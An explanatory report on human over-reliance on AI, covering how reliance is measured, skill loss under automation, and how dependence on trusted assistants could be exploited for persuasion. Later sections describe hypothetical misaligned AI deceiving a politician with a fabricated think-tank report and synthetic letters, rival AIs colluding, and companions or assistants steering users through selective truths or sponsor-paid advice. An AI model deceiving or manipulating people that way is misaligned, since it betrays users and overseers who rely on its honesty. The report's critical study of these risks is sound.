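# Human Over-Reliance on AI and Changing Social Roles as AI Handles Text, Voice, Images and Video

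## What over-reliance is and how it is measured

Over-reliance on artificial intelligence (AI) means accepting an AI system's output when that output is wrong or unsuited to the task. Psychologists and engineers studied the same problem in earlier kinds of automation. In 1997, Parasuraman and Riley distinguished misuse, which is relying on a machine too much, from disuse, which is ignoring it when it would have helped. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) traces current research back to that work. Interest has grown since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, because such chatbots answer questions on almost any subject and people bring them decisions about their health, work and marriages. Researchers worry about single mistakes and about slower changes: whether people stay able to judge what AI tells them, how easily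 it can persuade them, and what happens to the doctors, teachers, friends and officials whose work it partly takes over.

### The systems and their users

A large language model, the program behind a chatbot, cuts text into short pieces called tokens and turns each one into a vector, a long list of numbers that captures how the piece relates to others. A multimodal system, which takes in or produces more than one form of material, treats pictures and sound in much the same way. In a common design, one component computes a vector for each small patch of an image, and another does the same for brief slices of sound. A video becomes a series of sampled frames with a soundtrack. Training brings these vectors into the same mathematical space as the vectors for words. A photograph of a rash and the typed question "what is this?" then reach the model as one sequence, and the model can relate any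 part of the sequence to any other. To produce output, the model predicts tokens that become text, sound or pixels, or it passes instructions to a separate image or video generator. Designs differ, and companies publish little about how their newest systems work internally.

Google's *Q1 2026 earnings call* (2026) lists AI models for live spoken conversation and for generating music, images and video. The music model had generated over 150 million songs. Some systems also act without a prompt. Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026) describes OpenAI's "dots", which watch a user's email and calendar for changes and browse the web on a remote computer. They can also sign in to accounts with permission, but the user still confirms every payment.

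ChatGPT had more than 1.2 billion weekly users in December 2026, according to Mediasat, and over 100 million people were paying for it. OpenAI had already cited 1.2 billion in September. Three years earlier ChatGPT had 100 million weekly users, according to *OpenAI 称 ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家. Google's Gemini app has passed one billion monthly users, 350 million more than a year before, according to Rijo's *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (2026). Because OpenAI reports weekly users and Google monthly users, the two totals are not directly comparable.

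Much of this use no longer involves typing. An OpenAI product lead told Kantrowitz, in *OpenAI: ChatGPT Search Is About 20% of Google's* (2026), that 250 million people a week use ChatGPT's voice features, including dictation, and that users create 1.5 billion images a week. At the end of 2025, nearly one in six queries in AI Mode, Google's conversational form of search, used voice or images, according to Google's *Q4 earnings call*. By October 2026 the share was one in five, according to Free Press Journal's *'Google's AI Push Is Lifting Search'*, but that figure also includes documents, which may account for some of the rise.

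All of these figures are the companies' own counts. A weekly user may have asked for one recipe or spent forty hours drafting contracts, and we could not tell from either whether the person accepted anything false.

### Use, trust and dependence

Reliance is acting on an AI system's output, and it is not a problem in itself. A translator who runs every page through an AI system and catches its mistakes relies on it heavily but does not over-rely on it. Ibrahim and colleagues cite a 2023 case in which lawyers over-relied on a language model in a single court brief, which they filed with six citations to cases the model had made up.

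Under-reliance is the opposite error, rejecting output that is right. Calibrated reliance means following the system when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance, uses the word "appropriate" instead of "calibrated" and requires that the person tell good advice from bad and act on the difference. Someone who accepts everything from a very accurate system will get good results, but under this definition she is only complying. *Explain To Decide* (2023), an earlier review, found that definitions varied from paper to paper, and that Lee and See's foundational work on trust in automation gave examples of inappropriate reliance without defining the appropriate kind.

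Trust differs from reliance in being an attitude rather than a behaviour, but some definitions combine the two. *AI Risk Atlas* (2025), which presents IBM's catalogue of AI risks, describes reliance as how much a person trusts a model's output and potentially acts on it. That definition is reasonable for a risk register, but it causes problems in research because an overworked clerk, for example, may distrust a tool and still follow it to save time. Ibrahim and colleagues list saving time and reducing workload among the factors other than trust that shape reliance. A survey that asks people whether they trust AI therefore cannot replace a record of what they do with its answers.

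Automation bias is the tendency to favour a machine's suggestion over one's own judgement or contrary evidence, as when a driver follows the navigation system past a "road closed" sign. It is one of several causes of over-reliance. A clerk with a pile of files, for example, may over-rely on a machine without having this bias.

Dependence is a state in which a person or institution can no longer do without the system, or can do so only with great difficulty. Ibrahim and colleagues distinguish over-reliance, a failure of judgement in a particular instance, from overdependence, a pattern of letting the system replace one's own judgement and learning. Either can occur without the other. An accountant might catch every error her software makes and still be unable to close the books when it goes down, while a first-time user who believes one false answer has over-relied on the system without depending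 on it.

### A hundred questions

Suppose an AI system answers 100 questions and gets 80 right. The user follows 76 of the right answers and 16 of the wrong ones.

| | User follows | User rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI is right | 76 | 4 | 80 |
| AI is wrong | 16 | 4 | 20 |

Her over-reliance is the share of wrong answers that she follows, which is 16 out of 20, or 80%. Her under-reliance is the share of right answers that she rejects, which is 4 out of 80, or 5%. Her overall agreement rate of 92% is much less informative, because someone who followed all 80 right answers and 12 of the 20 wrong ones would have the same rate, with over-reliance of 60% and no under-reliance.

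The user shows some discernment, since she rejects a fifth of the wrong answers and only a twentieth of the right ones. If each question has a single right answer, she loses four points by rejecting four right answers. She can gain back four points by rejecting four wrong ones, but only if she answers all four of those questions correctly herself. Her score is therefore at most 80, the same as if she had accepted every answer.

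Suppose the AI is now right 98 times out of 100, and the user still follows 80% of its wrong answers. There are only two wrong answers to follow, so on average 1.6 errors get through, down from 16. An employer who counted errors would see a tenfold improvement, even though the user is no more careful than before.

Her habits have also become harder to measure. With two wrong answers in the set, her observed rate can only be 0, 50 or 100%, and a researcher who wanted twenty wrong answers would need about a thousand questions. The practical solution is to plant errors, which is one of Ibrahim and colleagues' proposals, but planted errors may be easier or harder to spot than the ones a system makes unaided. The rate also might not stay at 80% as the system improved. Ibrahim and colleagues expect errors to become harder to detect because the output around them grows more convincing.

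### When checking pays

Nobody checks everything, and nobody should. A simple rule, meant as an illustration and not as a published result, gives a sense of when a check is worth the trouble. Let *p* be the AI's reliability, the probability that a given answer is right. Let *d* be the chance that a check finds an error if there is one, *L* the loss from an error that gets through, and *c* the cost of checking. Then checking pays if

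(1 − *p*) × *d* × *L* > *c*

The left side is the average loss that a check prevents. With *L* = 100, *c* = 2 and *d* = 0.5, a system that is right 90% of the time gives 0.10 × 0.5 × 100 = 5, which is more than 2, so the user should check. At 98%, the left side falls to 1, which is half of *c*, so checking is not worthwhile. With these numbers, the break-even reliability is 96%.

A person who never checks the 98% system may therefore be behaving sensibly, even though she follows every one of its errors and so has an over-reliance rate of 100%. The rate describes what happens when the system fails, but whether she should change her habits also depends on the stakes. If the question concerns a drug dose and the loss from an error is 1,000 instead of 100, the same check saves 10 on average, and she should make it.

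The chance of finding an error matters as much as the AI's reliability. If the user of the 90% system knows little about the subject and has a *d* of 0.1, the check saves 1 but takes 2. Under the rule, then, a novice need not check a mediocre system for the same reason that an expert need not check a good one, which is a reason to be wary of treating the rule as advice. The rule considers each answer separately and holds *d* fixed, although a person who never checks may get worse at checking. It also ignores false alarms, like the four right answers that the user in the example rejected. Finally, it assumes that the person who does the check also suffers the loss from an error, but in a hospital the doctor spends the time and the patient suffers the loss.

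People can only guess at *p* and *d*. Ibrahim and colleagues describe earlier models of reliance based on similar quantities: how accurate the user thinks the AI is, how accurate she thinks she is, and what is at stake. A fluent, confident tone can raise the user's estimate of the AI's accuracy without making its answers more accurate.

### From the laboratory to the chatbot

The tally of a hundred questions can overstate over-reliance, because the user may have already believed a wrong answer before she saw the AI's. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) excludes such cases for that reason. Experimenters usually correct for this by asking people for an answer first, showing them the AI's, and then letting them revise. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) used sequences of 30 problems, with AI assistants that were right 71% or 64% of the time, and examined the problems on which the person's first answer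 differed from the AI's. Over-reliance is then the share of wrong recommendations that people switch to after first disagreeing. If the user in the example had reached ten of her sixteen wrong answers by herself, that would leave ten wrong AI answers that she first disagreed with. She switched to six of them, so her rate drops from 80% to 60%.

Studies also use different denominators. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), which observed teams answering questions with AI help, reports over-reliance in 1.7% of cases where the humans were initially right and under-reliance in 3.9% of cases where the AI could have helped. As worded, the first denominator seems to include many cases where the AI was also right and so could not have misled anyone. The 1.7% may reflect careful teams, but it is not comparable with the 80% above.

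When the answer is a number, researchers can use a finer measure called the weight of advice. It is the distance a person moves from their first guess towards the AI's answer, divided by the distance between the two. If someone guesses that a jar holds 200 beans, hears 300 from the AI and settles on 280, they have moved 80 of the 100 beans between the two answers, so the weight is 0.8. Other studies measure only whether the person and the AI together do better than the person alone.

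These methods assume a first answer, a piece of advice and a final decision, but in a conversation with a chatbot, often none of the three can be clearly identified. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that influence builds up over many exchanges, through the framing of a problem as much as through any recommendation. A user may keep the structure of a draft letter but delete one of its claims. If she asks whether to leave her job, there is no known correct answer to compare her decision with. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest measuring how much of the system's text remains in the user's final version, tracking whether people open the sources a chatbot cites, and judging reliance by outcomes, sometimes weeks later. The outcome measure seems the weakest. Under their definition, a person who relies on the system and does not get the result she wanted has over-relied, so a patient who follows sound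 advice and stays ill would count.

There is so far only rough evidence of over-reliance outside the laboratory. Ibrahim and colleagues had three language models sort 1,339 reports in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms and near-harms, and counted a case as over-reliance only when all three agreed. The number of such cases rose between 2015 and 2025 as AI spread, and they continued to appear steadily among reported incidents. The researchers acknowledge that the known harms are often isolated cases, which they attribute partly to the lack of good measures. That may be right, but the known harms could also be isolated because the problem is small. An incident database can't show which explanation is correct, because it doesn't record the wrong answers that people caught, which are needed to calculate a rate of over-reliance.

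## The case that people will lose the ability to check AI

People who rely on a machine may lose the skill they need to catch its mistakes. This harm would be slower than the kind recorded in incident databases, and it would leave few records. Psychologists were already arguing that this could happen in control rooms and cockpits almost forty years before ChatGPT.

### What automation leaves people to do

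In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about industrial plants and aircraft, Lisanne Bainbridge argued that engineers automate a process because they consider its human operator unreliable, but leave that operator the tasks they can't work out how to automate. The operator has to watch the system and take over when it fails.

Taking over from an automated system requires skill. An experienced operator can move a plant smoothly to a new level of output with few adjustments, while a novice overshoots and the output swings back and forth around the target. Skills fade without use, so an experienced operator who has spent years watching screens may have become a novice again. He also takes over only when something has gone wrong, which is when he needs more skill than usual. Bainbridge thought that knowledge of the plant fades too, and that it develops only through use and feedback, so classroom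 teaching is a poor substitute. Operators who ran plants by hand would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing, but an operator responding to an alarm doesn't have that time.

Watching is also hard, because even highly motivated people cannot keep up effective attention for more than about half an hour if very little happens. Making the operator keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. An alarm can alert the operator to problems, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm breaks. And if the company installed the computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, the operator can't verify each decision, only judge whether it looks acceptable.

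Bainbridge worried that the first automated plants relied on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that later generations would not have those skills. She concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators get the least practice from daily work. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) extends her argument to procedures and training. It argues that designers treat variation in how people work as a liability, although few of their solutions would work without that variation.

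Bainbridge's paper draws on other people's studies and contains no experiment of its own on skill loss, but later writers have continued to use its ideas. *The ironies of automation... still going strong at 30?* (Baxter, Rooksby and colleagues, 2012) uses case studies from three fields to find where the ironies persisted, and a blog series, *AI and the ironies of automation*, applies them to office workers who supervise AI agents. Her argument fits AI imperfectly, because her operators worked under time pressure, while someone reviewing a draft contract can take all afternoon. She thought that people without time pressure could be impressive problem solvers. But her point about practice still applies, since a lawyer who no longer drafts contracts may get worse at seeing what is missing from one.

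### How the loop works

The checking rule introduced earlier shows how this could happen with a chatbot. In this example, the AI system is right 90% of the time, each error that gets through costs the user 100, and each check costs her 2. If she catches half of the errors when she checks, each check saves her 5 on average, which is more than it costs, so she should check.

She has about a one-in-three chance of getting ten right answers in a row. If that happens, she may overestimate the system's reliability, and if she puts it above 96%, checking will seem a waste of time. She then checks less and gets less practice at finding errors. Suppose that her chance of finding an error drops from 0.5 to 0.1. A check now saves 1 and still costs 2, so it really is a waste of time, although the AI has not improved. With these numbers, checking is worthwhile only if her chance of finding an error is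 above 0.2.

Unless missed errors surface later, a person who is losing the ability to check AI will not notice the loss, because an error she misses looks just like a right answer. If a system is right 90% of the time and she checks everything, finding half of the errors makes it seem right 95% of the time. Finding only a tenth of them makes it seem right 99% of the time, so the system appears to improve as her skill declines.

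Across 100 answers, the skilled user who checks everything loses 500 to missed errors and spends 200 on checking, for a total of 700. Once she has lost her skill and stopped checking, she loses 1,000. Checking everything again without the skill would bring the total to 1,100, so she is better off not checking, but she is still 300 worse off than when she started.

The central step in this model, that her detection rate falls, is an assumption. The rate may fall only slightly or not at all, a question that the experiments on skill loss discussed later address. One expensive mistake could also make her trust the system less while she still knows how to check it.

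### "Slopworld 2035"

"Slopworld 2035", a 2025 short story with a long commentary, imagines a whole society losing its competence. Its author dismisses most stories in which a superintelligent machine destroys humanity, but argues that AI less able than people could also bring disaster through hype, overconfidence and misplaced trust.

In the story, a corporation called Vastum buys an architecture firm and replaces 99% of its architects with a chatbot. A developer named Thom Bradley tells the chatbot what he wants in an apartment building, sees a nearly photographic model and is delighted. The chatbot only fills in a form. A conventional program assembles the building from a library of ready-made rooms, underpaid workers in India step in when a customer gets frustrated, and the one remaining architect swaps in cheaper materials. The basement is in the wrong place for the local pipes, and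 the design has no boiler room. The tenants get black mould and enormous air-conditioning bills. Bradley still makes more money than he would have with human architects, because Vastum charges so little. Vastum's investors cover its losses in the hope that the AI will improve.

The same thing happens across the economy. Only AI investment is keeping the economy afloat, but progress has stalled in fields without plentiful data. Companies replace their experts anyway and dismiss their protests as self-interest. Scientific journals accept AI-written papers, politicians gut education, and people ask chatbots what to think. Most politicians in both American parties have invested in AI companies, which also control most of the media.

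A shrinking group of experts patches the mistakes until they can no longer keep up. Planes crash after 90% of air traffic controllers are dismissed, and blackouts and shortages follow. A true believer from Vastum, now in charge of US military reform, takes a chatbot's advice to rebuild the nuclear warning system with AI. An AI code checker reports that the new system has no errors, and the system performs well in over a million hours of simulations. A few months after it is connected to the launch system, it mistakes a cluster of balloons for missiles and starts a nuclear war.

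The author thinks this is very unlikely, and many things would have to go wrong together. AI would have to stall below the level of human experts while buyers failed to tell good work from bad. Companies would have to profit from the bad work, and an oligarchy would have to be strong enough to override public opposition. A government would also have to let software start a nuclear war without a person stopping it.

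The assumption that AI progress will stall is now the most doubtful of these. The author based it partly on language models' failure at new mathematical olympiad problems, and models have since gone well beyond those. The author expected some progress, but argued that the danger would remain as long as people's faith in AI grew faster than its abilities. That is right up to a point, but it is harder to imagine a company selling mouldy apartments if a competitor's AI can design dry ones. The assumption of an oligarchy is also doubtful. The author notes that the public already has a negative view of AI and technology companies, and expects a backlash to bring regulation long before things get this bad.

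Most of the story is also a poor example of Bainbridge's argument. Her operators stop paying attention because the machine works, whereas Vastum's tenants know their buildings don't work, so the author needs captured politicians and a captured press to explain why nobody fixes them. The warning system is a better example, because it passes every test and then fails on something the tests did not cover, when few experts are left to object. Better AI makes this part more plausible in one respect, because officials would have better reasons to trust such a system.

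### Enfeeblement and "The Machine Stops"

The AI safety researchers Dan Hendrycks and Mantas Mazeika use the word "enfeeblement" for the loss of competence across a whole society. In *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022), they describe people delegating a growing number of important functions to machines until know-how erodes and humanity can no longer govern itself. They compare the result to the film *WALL-E*. This is a much larger claim than Bainbridge's. An operator who has forgotten how to run a plant can call a competent colleague. Enfeeblement would leave no such colleagues, so people in many fields would have to lose their skills at about the same time.

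E. M. Forster imagined such a society in his short story "The Machine Stops" (1909). People live alone in underground rooms, where a global Machine supplies their air, food and medicine and lets them talk to one another through screens. Nobody understands the whole Machine any more. When it begins to fail, people complain about the noises in their music and the foul bathwater, then get used to both. Eventually they learn that the apparatus that repairs the Machine is broken too. The Machine stops and they die, although a few people survive on the surface.

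Forster's broken mending apparatus poses the same problem as Bainbridge's broken alarm, which she described 74 years later. His characters can hear that the music is wrong, but after a while they stop minding, which the arithmetic above doesn't account for. In this way, a society could lose the ability to correct its machines even if everyone still detected errors at the same rate.

### What 272 experts thought

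Researchers have asked experts how likely any of this is. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 AI risk specialists from 37 countries about 24 risks. They used the Delphi method, in which panellists answer anonymously, see one another's ratings and reasons, and can then revise their own. The study ran for three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 people completed all three.

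For each risk they said they knew about, panellists divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely they thought each was over the next five years. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses. The researchers turned these answers into an average severity score between 1 and 5. Every panellist also chose the three risks that worried them most.

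"Overreliance and unsafe use" ranked eighth of the 24 risks as a top concern but 20th by severity. Saeri and colleagues suggest that panellists may have picked risks outside their own fields that stood out to them, or may have had worries that the severity scale didn't capture. For each of the 24 risks, including over-reliance, the experts' average estimate of the probability of a catastrophe by 2030 was at least 5%, even if governments and companies took practical, cost-effective precautions.

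That seems far too high for over-reliance. The researchers describe the probabilities as summaries of expert belief, not calibrated frequencies. Some panellists nominated themselves, and people who volunteer for a survey about AI risk may be more worried than their colleagues. Research on long-range forecasting has found that experts in a field often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than people with a record of accurate forecasts do.

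The low ranking doesn't show that the loop is harmless either. The study defines over-reliance much more broadly than this report does, including emotional dependence and criminals' exploitation of people's trust. It puts becoming "cognitively enfeebled" under a separate risk, the loss of human agency, so neither rating measures the ability to check on its own. One panellist ruled out negligible harm because a court brief with invented citations could easily cost $10,000, but that concern is about single mistakes. Another came closer to Bainbridge, writing that people lose their suspicion of AI over time because it is nearly accurate. Five years is also a short time for a generation to lose its skills, and the researchers acknowledge that panellists may find it harder to picture gradual social change on their scale than a cyberattack.

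A survey like this can show what informed people worry about and how much they disagree, but the panellists' answers don't measure whether anyone's detection rate has fallen.

### Whether people need the skill and can relearn it

The weakest part of the case is the step from people getting worse at checking AI to disaster. Disaster follows only if they still need the skill and cannot regain it in time.

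People often don't need the ability to check AI. In the earlier example of the 98% system, even a perfect check only breaks even, so a user loses nothing by being unable to check. In the drug dose example, where mistakes are more serious, checking is worthwhile for anyone who can find more than a tenth of the errors. The skill therefore stays useful longest where mistakes do the most harm. Checking something may also take less skill than making it. Bradley's tenants could see the mould even though they could not have designed a building. A second AI system could do some of the checking if it doesn't make the same mistakes as the first. In "Slopworld 2035", the code checker that approves the warning system is also an AI.

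Relearning is often possible too. In the example of the 90% system, a user who gets her detection rate back to 0.5 gains 3 on each answer compared with not checking. Training that costs 3,000 would pay for itself after a thousand answers, so an employer who noticed the problem would have a reason to pay for it. Bainbridge thought that operators could keep their skills by running the plant by hand for a short period in each shift or practising on a simulator. No simulator can reproduce a fault that nobody has thought of, so she also recommended teaching general strategies for unfamiliar problems. Some operators wanted the practice. She knew of an automated plant where managers had to be present at night to stop the operators switching it to manual.

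But retraining takes weeks or months, and an emergency may last minutes. Bainbridge advised shutting a process down automatically if that was simple and cheap, but this is not possible with an aircraft in flight. A company whose AI drafts bad contracts can stop using it and hire a lawyer. The argument is therefore strongest for systems that fail suddenly, do great damage and cannot be switched off, which does not describe most of what people now use chatbots for.

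There must also be a lawyer for the company to hire. If law firms stop recruiting juniors because AI does the work that juniors used to learn from, the profession could, over thirty years, lose its ability to check AI even if no lawyer forgets anything. This seems the most credible version of the case because it doesn't depend on how fast skills fade. The loss would also be slow enough for the profession to see it coming. Firms would then have to decide whether to pay to train people whose work they don't yet need, and each would prefer to hire lawyers trained by someone else.

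## The case that dependence makes people easier to steer

When a profession can no longer check AI, it is exposed to deliberate errors as well as accidental ones, and someone may choose the errors that do the most damage. Suppose an AI adviser answers 1,000 questions and gets one wrong. Ten of the questions have 100,000 at stake each, and the other 990 have only 10 each. An error that falls at random costs about 1,010 on average, but someone who chooses where it falls can make it cost 100,000.

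On this view, whoever shapes a trusted AI gains influence over the people who depend on it. That might be an advertiser, the company that built the system, or a government with power over the company. It might also be the AI itself, if it is misaligned, meaning it has aims its developers did not intend. Most of the writing in favour of this view is speculative, and the writers generally admit this.

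### Arguments, trust and information

An AI could gain this influence by making better arguments, earning trust with a record of good advice, or controlling what information a person sees. Writers often call all three persuasion, but dependence matters more to some than to others.

There are good reasons to expect AI to argue well. *Artificial Influence* (2023) notes that a machine can draft many replies and send the one most likely to work. It can also continue a conversation indefinitely. In experiments that Clark (2026) describes in *Import AI 462*, AI was already more persuasive than expert humans in text conversations. However, a chatbot lacks body language and first-hand experience, such as having eaten at a restaurant it reviews. A good argument can work on someone who has never used the system before, so dependence matters much more to trust and information than to persuasion by argument.

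People are more easily persuaded by an assistant that has given them good advice before than by a stranger saying the same thing. Much of this trust is sensible. But a record of good advice is mainly evidence that the assistant is competent, and may not be evidence that it is honest on a particular subject. Two assistants might each be right 95% of the time, except that one lies about a single product because the assistant's owner sells that product. After 500 answers about recipes, train times and tax forms, a user still can't tell which assistant she has, because both would have given her equally good answers on those subjects.

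An assistant can steer a user's opinion using only true statements. If there are ten good studies of a policy, five favourable and five unfavourable, it can describe four of the favourable studies and only the weakest unfavourable one without writing a false sentence. A user who checked each sentence would find no errors, and a researcher counting the false statements the user accepted would find none.

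### Barnes's companion and assistant

*Risks from AI persuasion* (2021), by the AI safety researcher Beth Barnes, suggests that an AI company might be able to give every voter the equivalent of a charismatic and opinionated spouse, which no political campaign can do. Barnes thinks that friends and partners have much more influence than strangers do, and that the supply of personal attention limits persuasion today. Barnes also gives reasons to doubt that people are easy to persuade. Our ancestors could gain by manipulating one another, so evolution should have left few easy ways for a stranger to change someone's mind. Political canvassing seems to have small effects, and only about 5% of Americans switched their party leaning between 2011 and 2017.

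She describes a companion that has an even chance of forming an emotional bond with a given person after some months. It would then affect that person's opinions about as much as such a spouse would, and whoever ran it would choose the opinions. She also describes an assistant that is reliably right about daily matters, which users can check for themselves. They start to ask it about matters they can't check, and eventually read the news in its summaries. The assistant thus uses the trust it has earned to gain control over the information they see. OpenAI's "dots" have some of the access this assistant would need, but watching someone's calendar gives far less control than choosing their news.

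Barnes gave each of these systems a 30% chance of becoming technically possible at least a year before AI could make long-term strategic plans. Once AI could make such plans, she expected the danger from AI that seeks power for itself to matter more. She gave a 15% chance to a much stronger system, one as likely as not to become a person's most trusted source despite a warning that it might be lying. She called all these numbers "very made-up".

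Barnes's best argument is that it is easier to train a model to persuade people than to explain things correctly. At $20 an hour, $100 million pays for 30 million ten-minute conversations, and each participant can report afterward whether they changed their mind. Correct explanations are harder to train for because an expert has to check them. A company may therefore build a persuasive system unintentionally, simply by training on customers' ratings. In Barnes's central scenario, assistants learn to give people compelling arguments for what they already believe and weak versions of the opposing arguments.

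That would be bad for public debate, but it is a weak form of steering, since flattery leaves people's views roughly as they were. Training an AI to change those views is harder. As Barnes acknowledges, what people say just after a conversation may not be what they really believe, and a company would have to follow them for weeks or months to find out. She thought this would get easier once people talked to AI regularly.

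### Ideologies that lock themselves in

Her larger worry is about ideologies, including religions. The ones that grow tend to be those whose followers spread them and hold on to them, but at present this process leaks. Children reject what their parents taught them, and false ideas run into awkward facts. Persuasive AI could stop many of the leaks. If 70% of each generation keeps its parents' ideology, only 24% of the original share remains after four generations. If personal AI tutors raised the rate to 95%, 81% would remain. (These figures are only an illustration.)

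Parents who fear that a rival group's AI could convert their children have a reason to allow only their own group's AI, and parents in the rival group have the same reason. In Barnes's pessimistic scenario, set ten years ahead, authoritarian states choose what the tutors teach, while in democracies parents and the state share that influence. Groups become almost completely isolated from one another, and society makes worse decisions because people's beliefs depend more on power than on the quality of the arguments.

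Barnes's optimistic scenario also relies on filters. Independent groups set standards for truthful AI, and most people use browser extensions that block content unless it comes from a certified human or AI. So an AI that controls what people see could protect them from manipulation or be used to manipulate them, depending on whose AI they trusted first. Barnes thinks there is probably a point of no return, after which those who control persuasive systems could also take over any attempt to certify honest ones.

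Kokotajlo (2020) had made a similar argument a year earlier in *Persuasion Tools*, an essay for the research group Center on Long-Term Risk. The tools he describes include recommendation algorithms that feed people news and a "coach" that reads a conversation and tells its human user what to say next. He expected larger ideologies to have the money and data to build better tools, leaving fewer, more powerful ideologies, each with fewer breakaway sects. An imperfect tool could still matter, since a coach that made requests 30% more likely to succeed would be a big deal.

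Kokotajlo expected society's ability to find the truth to decline, but not suddenly or massively, because the tools would improve slowly and defences would improve too. He saw a 5% chance that the problem was more important than AI alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend. Barnes estimated that the problem was perhaps a tenth of the size of the usual alignment risks.

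The two writers disagree about the recent past, which supplies most of the evidence. *Persuasion Tools* treats the internet as a warning, because public reasoning seemed to its author to have got worse over the previous decade. Barnes thinks that social media probably hasn't increased polarisation and that most past alarms of this kind were wrong. If she is right, a technology that gave propagandists far more data and reach did less harm than people feared. In her central scenario, AI tutors indoctrinate children only slightly better than existing schools do, and the jump from 70% to 95% would require much better indoctrination than that.

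In a comment on her essay, Kokotajlo offered a more mundane version. He imagined that by 2026 AI would make censorship a hundred times cheaper, with one censor doing the work of hundreds, and propaganda twice as effective. He thought such a world would be very dangerous, even though nobody in it falls for a chatbot. He had no figures for either trend and said he would love to see someone collect them. This version is more plausible than the isolated groups because it needs no new habits from the public. For the same reason, it has little to do with dependence, since a state can censor people who have never used an AI assistant.

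### Relationships that last

The makers of AI companions already try to keep people talking. *Artificial Influence* describes Xiaoice, a Chinese chatbot designed to maximise the number of exchanges in each session. Its developers reported an average of 23, compared with nine when people text each other. The paper cites 660 million users between 2014 and 2020, but this overstates the number of relationships, since Barnes gives only two to three million users for Xiaoice's "Virtual Lover" service. Some people do become attached, such as a user of Replika, a similar product, who described the chatbot to researchers as a "wife kind of thing".

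A celebrity who endorses a restaurant gives everyone the same advertisement, but a virtual partner could wait until its user says he is hungry and then name a restaurant that has paid for the mention. In the paper's political example, the partner asks the user what he thought of a televised debate and steers the conversation until he doubts one of the candidates. It could raise different doubts with each user, and no journalist would see them.

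The paper also raises a legal problem. The US Federal Trade Commission doesn't evaluate boasts like "this is the best product ever", presumably because customers know to discount them in an advertisement. They may not discount the same words from an assistant they trust. Protections that rely on people recognising a sales pitch would get weaker as people grew closer to their assistants.

None of this shows that an AI companion can change how someone votes. Long conversations create opportunities for influence, but people can be married for years without adopting their spouse's politics. After an obvious pitch, users could lose the trust that made the companion valuable to the advertiser. A company that wanted to keep its subscribers would have to keep such influence rare or subtle, which would limit the effect and make it harder to detect.

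### The trusted adviser

*Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations*, a 2026 essay, applies the argument about trust to government. Its author thinks people are wrong to picture AI persuasion as a salesman's pitch. In the main example, an AI falsely tells a busy politician that her longtime adviser is secretly undermining her. Over the next month, her chief of staff mentions that the adviser has hardly been at work, a think tank publishes graphs that make his foreign policy advice look consistently bad, and constituents write angrily about an issue he told her to ignore. When she asks the AI for evidence in his favor, it gives her the weakest there is. She also remembers once dismissing its warning about an infrastructure bill, after which her state spent $40 million on emergency repairs.

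The AI fabricated the think tank's report, and some of the letters are synthetic. She ends up with six sources that seem to confirm the claim, but all of them trace back, directly or indirectly, to the same AI.

Suppose she thinks there is a 1% chance that her adviser is disloyal, and that a source is four times as likely to report trouble if he is disloyal as if he is loyal. Six independent reports would justify raising her estimate to about 98%. If all six repeat a single report, she should raise it only to about 4%, and if the AI would have produced them whether or not he was loyal, she should stay at 1%. So if she is wrong about where the reports came from, she can reason correctly and still go from 1% to 98%.

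Suspicion would also put her at a disadvantage. The author expects politicians who double-check a very capable AI to move more slowly than rivals who trust it, and to lose to them. The checking rule still applies, but how much she loses by checking now depends partly on her competitors.

The essay claims that the AI could convince most people of something slightly crazy, such as that a trusted colleague is disloyal, but not that one plus one is three. It assumes AI that outperforms people at every job they can do remotely, which is far more capability than Barnes needs for her assistant.

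A rival AI might expose the lie. The author hopes so but doubts it, because the two AIs might collude or the rival might never see the false claim. Even if the AIs argued in front of the politician, she might just pick a favourite. This seems too gloomy about politics. Her opponents would love to show that a machine had fooled her, and they need an AI only to help them look for the lie, not to expose it on its own initiative. But if both parties use the same company's model, her opponents may not get that help.

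In the comments, a reader objected that politicians already have biased technical advisers, who often exaggerate the threats their own field studies, and some of whom have political leanings. These advisers have a fair amount of influence, the reader argued, but they haven't ruined any democracies. The reader expected AI advisers to be a similar problem unless events became so confusing that leaders had to defer to them on almost everything. The reader also asked what disaster an AI could talk people into that a human adviser could not.

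The author replied that a misguided human adviser has trouble reaching many decision-makers at once, and that the politician still does most of the thinking about whether the advice is true and what the adviser stands to gain. An AI would both advise her and summarise her documents and conversations, so it would sit between her and anyone who disagreed. The author had no particular disaster in mind, but suggested that many smaller decisions might add up to one.

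The point about reach is the stronger half of this reply. If a hundred legislators have a hundred advisers with different biases, those biases partly cancel out when they vote. If all of them consult one model, they share its biases, and voting doesn't cancel them out. The claim that politicians will stop thinking for themselves is more of an assumption. The reader accepted that the temptation to defer to such a capable AI would be large, but thought "persuasion" was the wrong word for it. That correction is fair, because an AI that has been right so often doesn't need to be eloquent for a politician to defer to it.

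### Assistants that people wear

An AI could act through text in all of these scenarios, although some of the writers also imagine avatars and fake video. Louis Rosenberg (2026), a virtual reality pioneer and chief scientist at Unanimous AI, imagines assistants built into glasses, pendants and earbuds. They would pick up what the wearer sees and hears, track where she is, who she is with and what she is trying to do, and whisper advice without being asked.

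Rosenberg calls such a device a prosthetic instead of a tool. A tool such as a bicycle amplifies a person's effort and leaves her in control. A prosthetic also affects the person, observes how she reacts and adjusts what it does next, in a feedback loop like the one a thermostat uses to control a room. If a sponsor has paid for the advice, the device uses this loop to steer the wearer toward what the sponsor wants.

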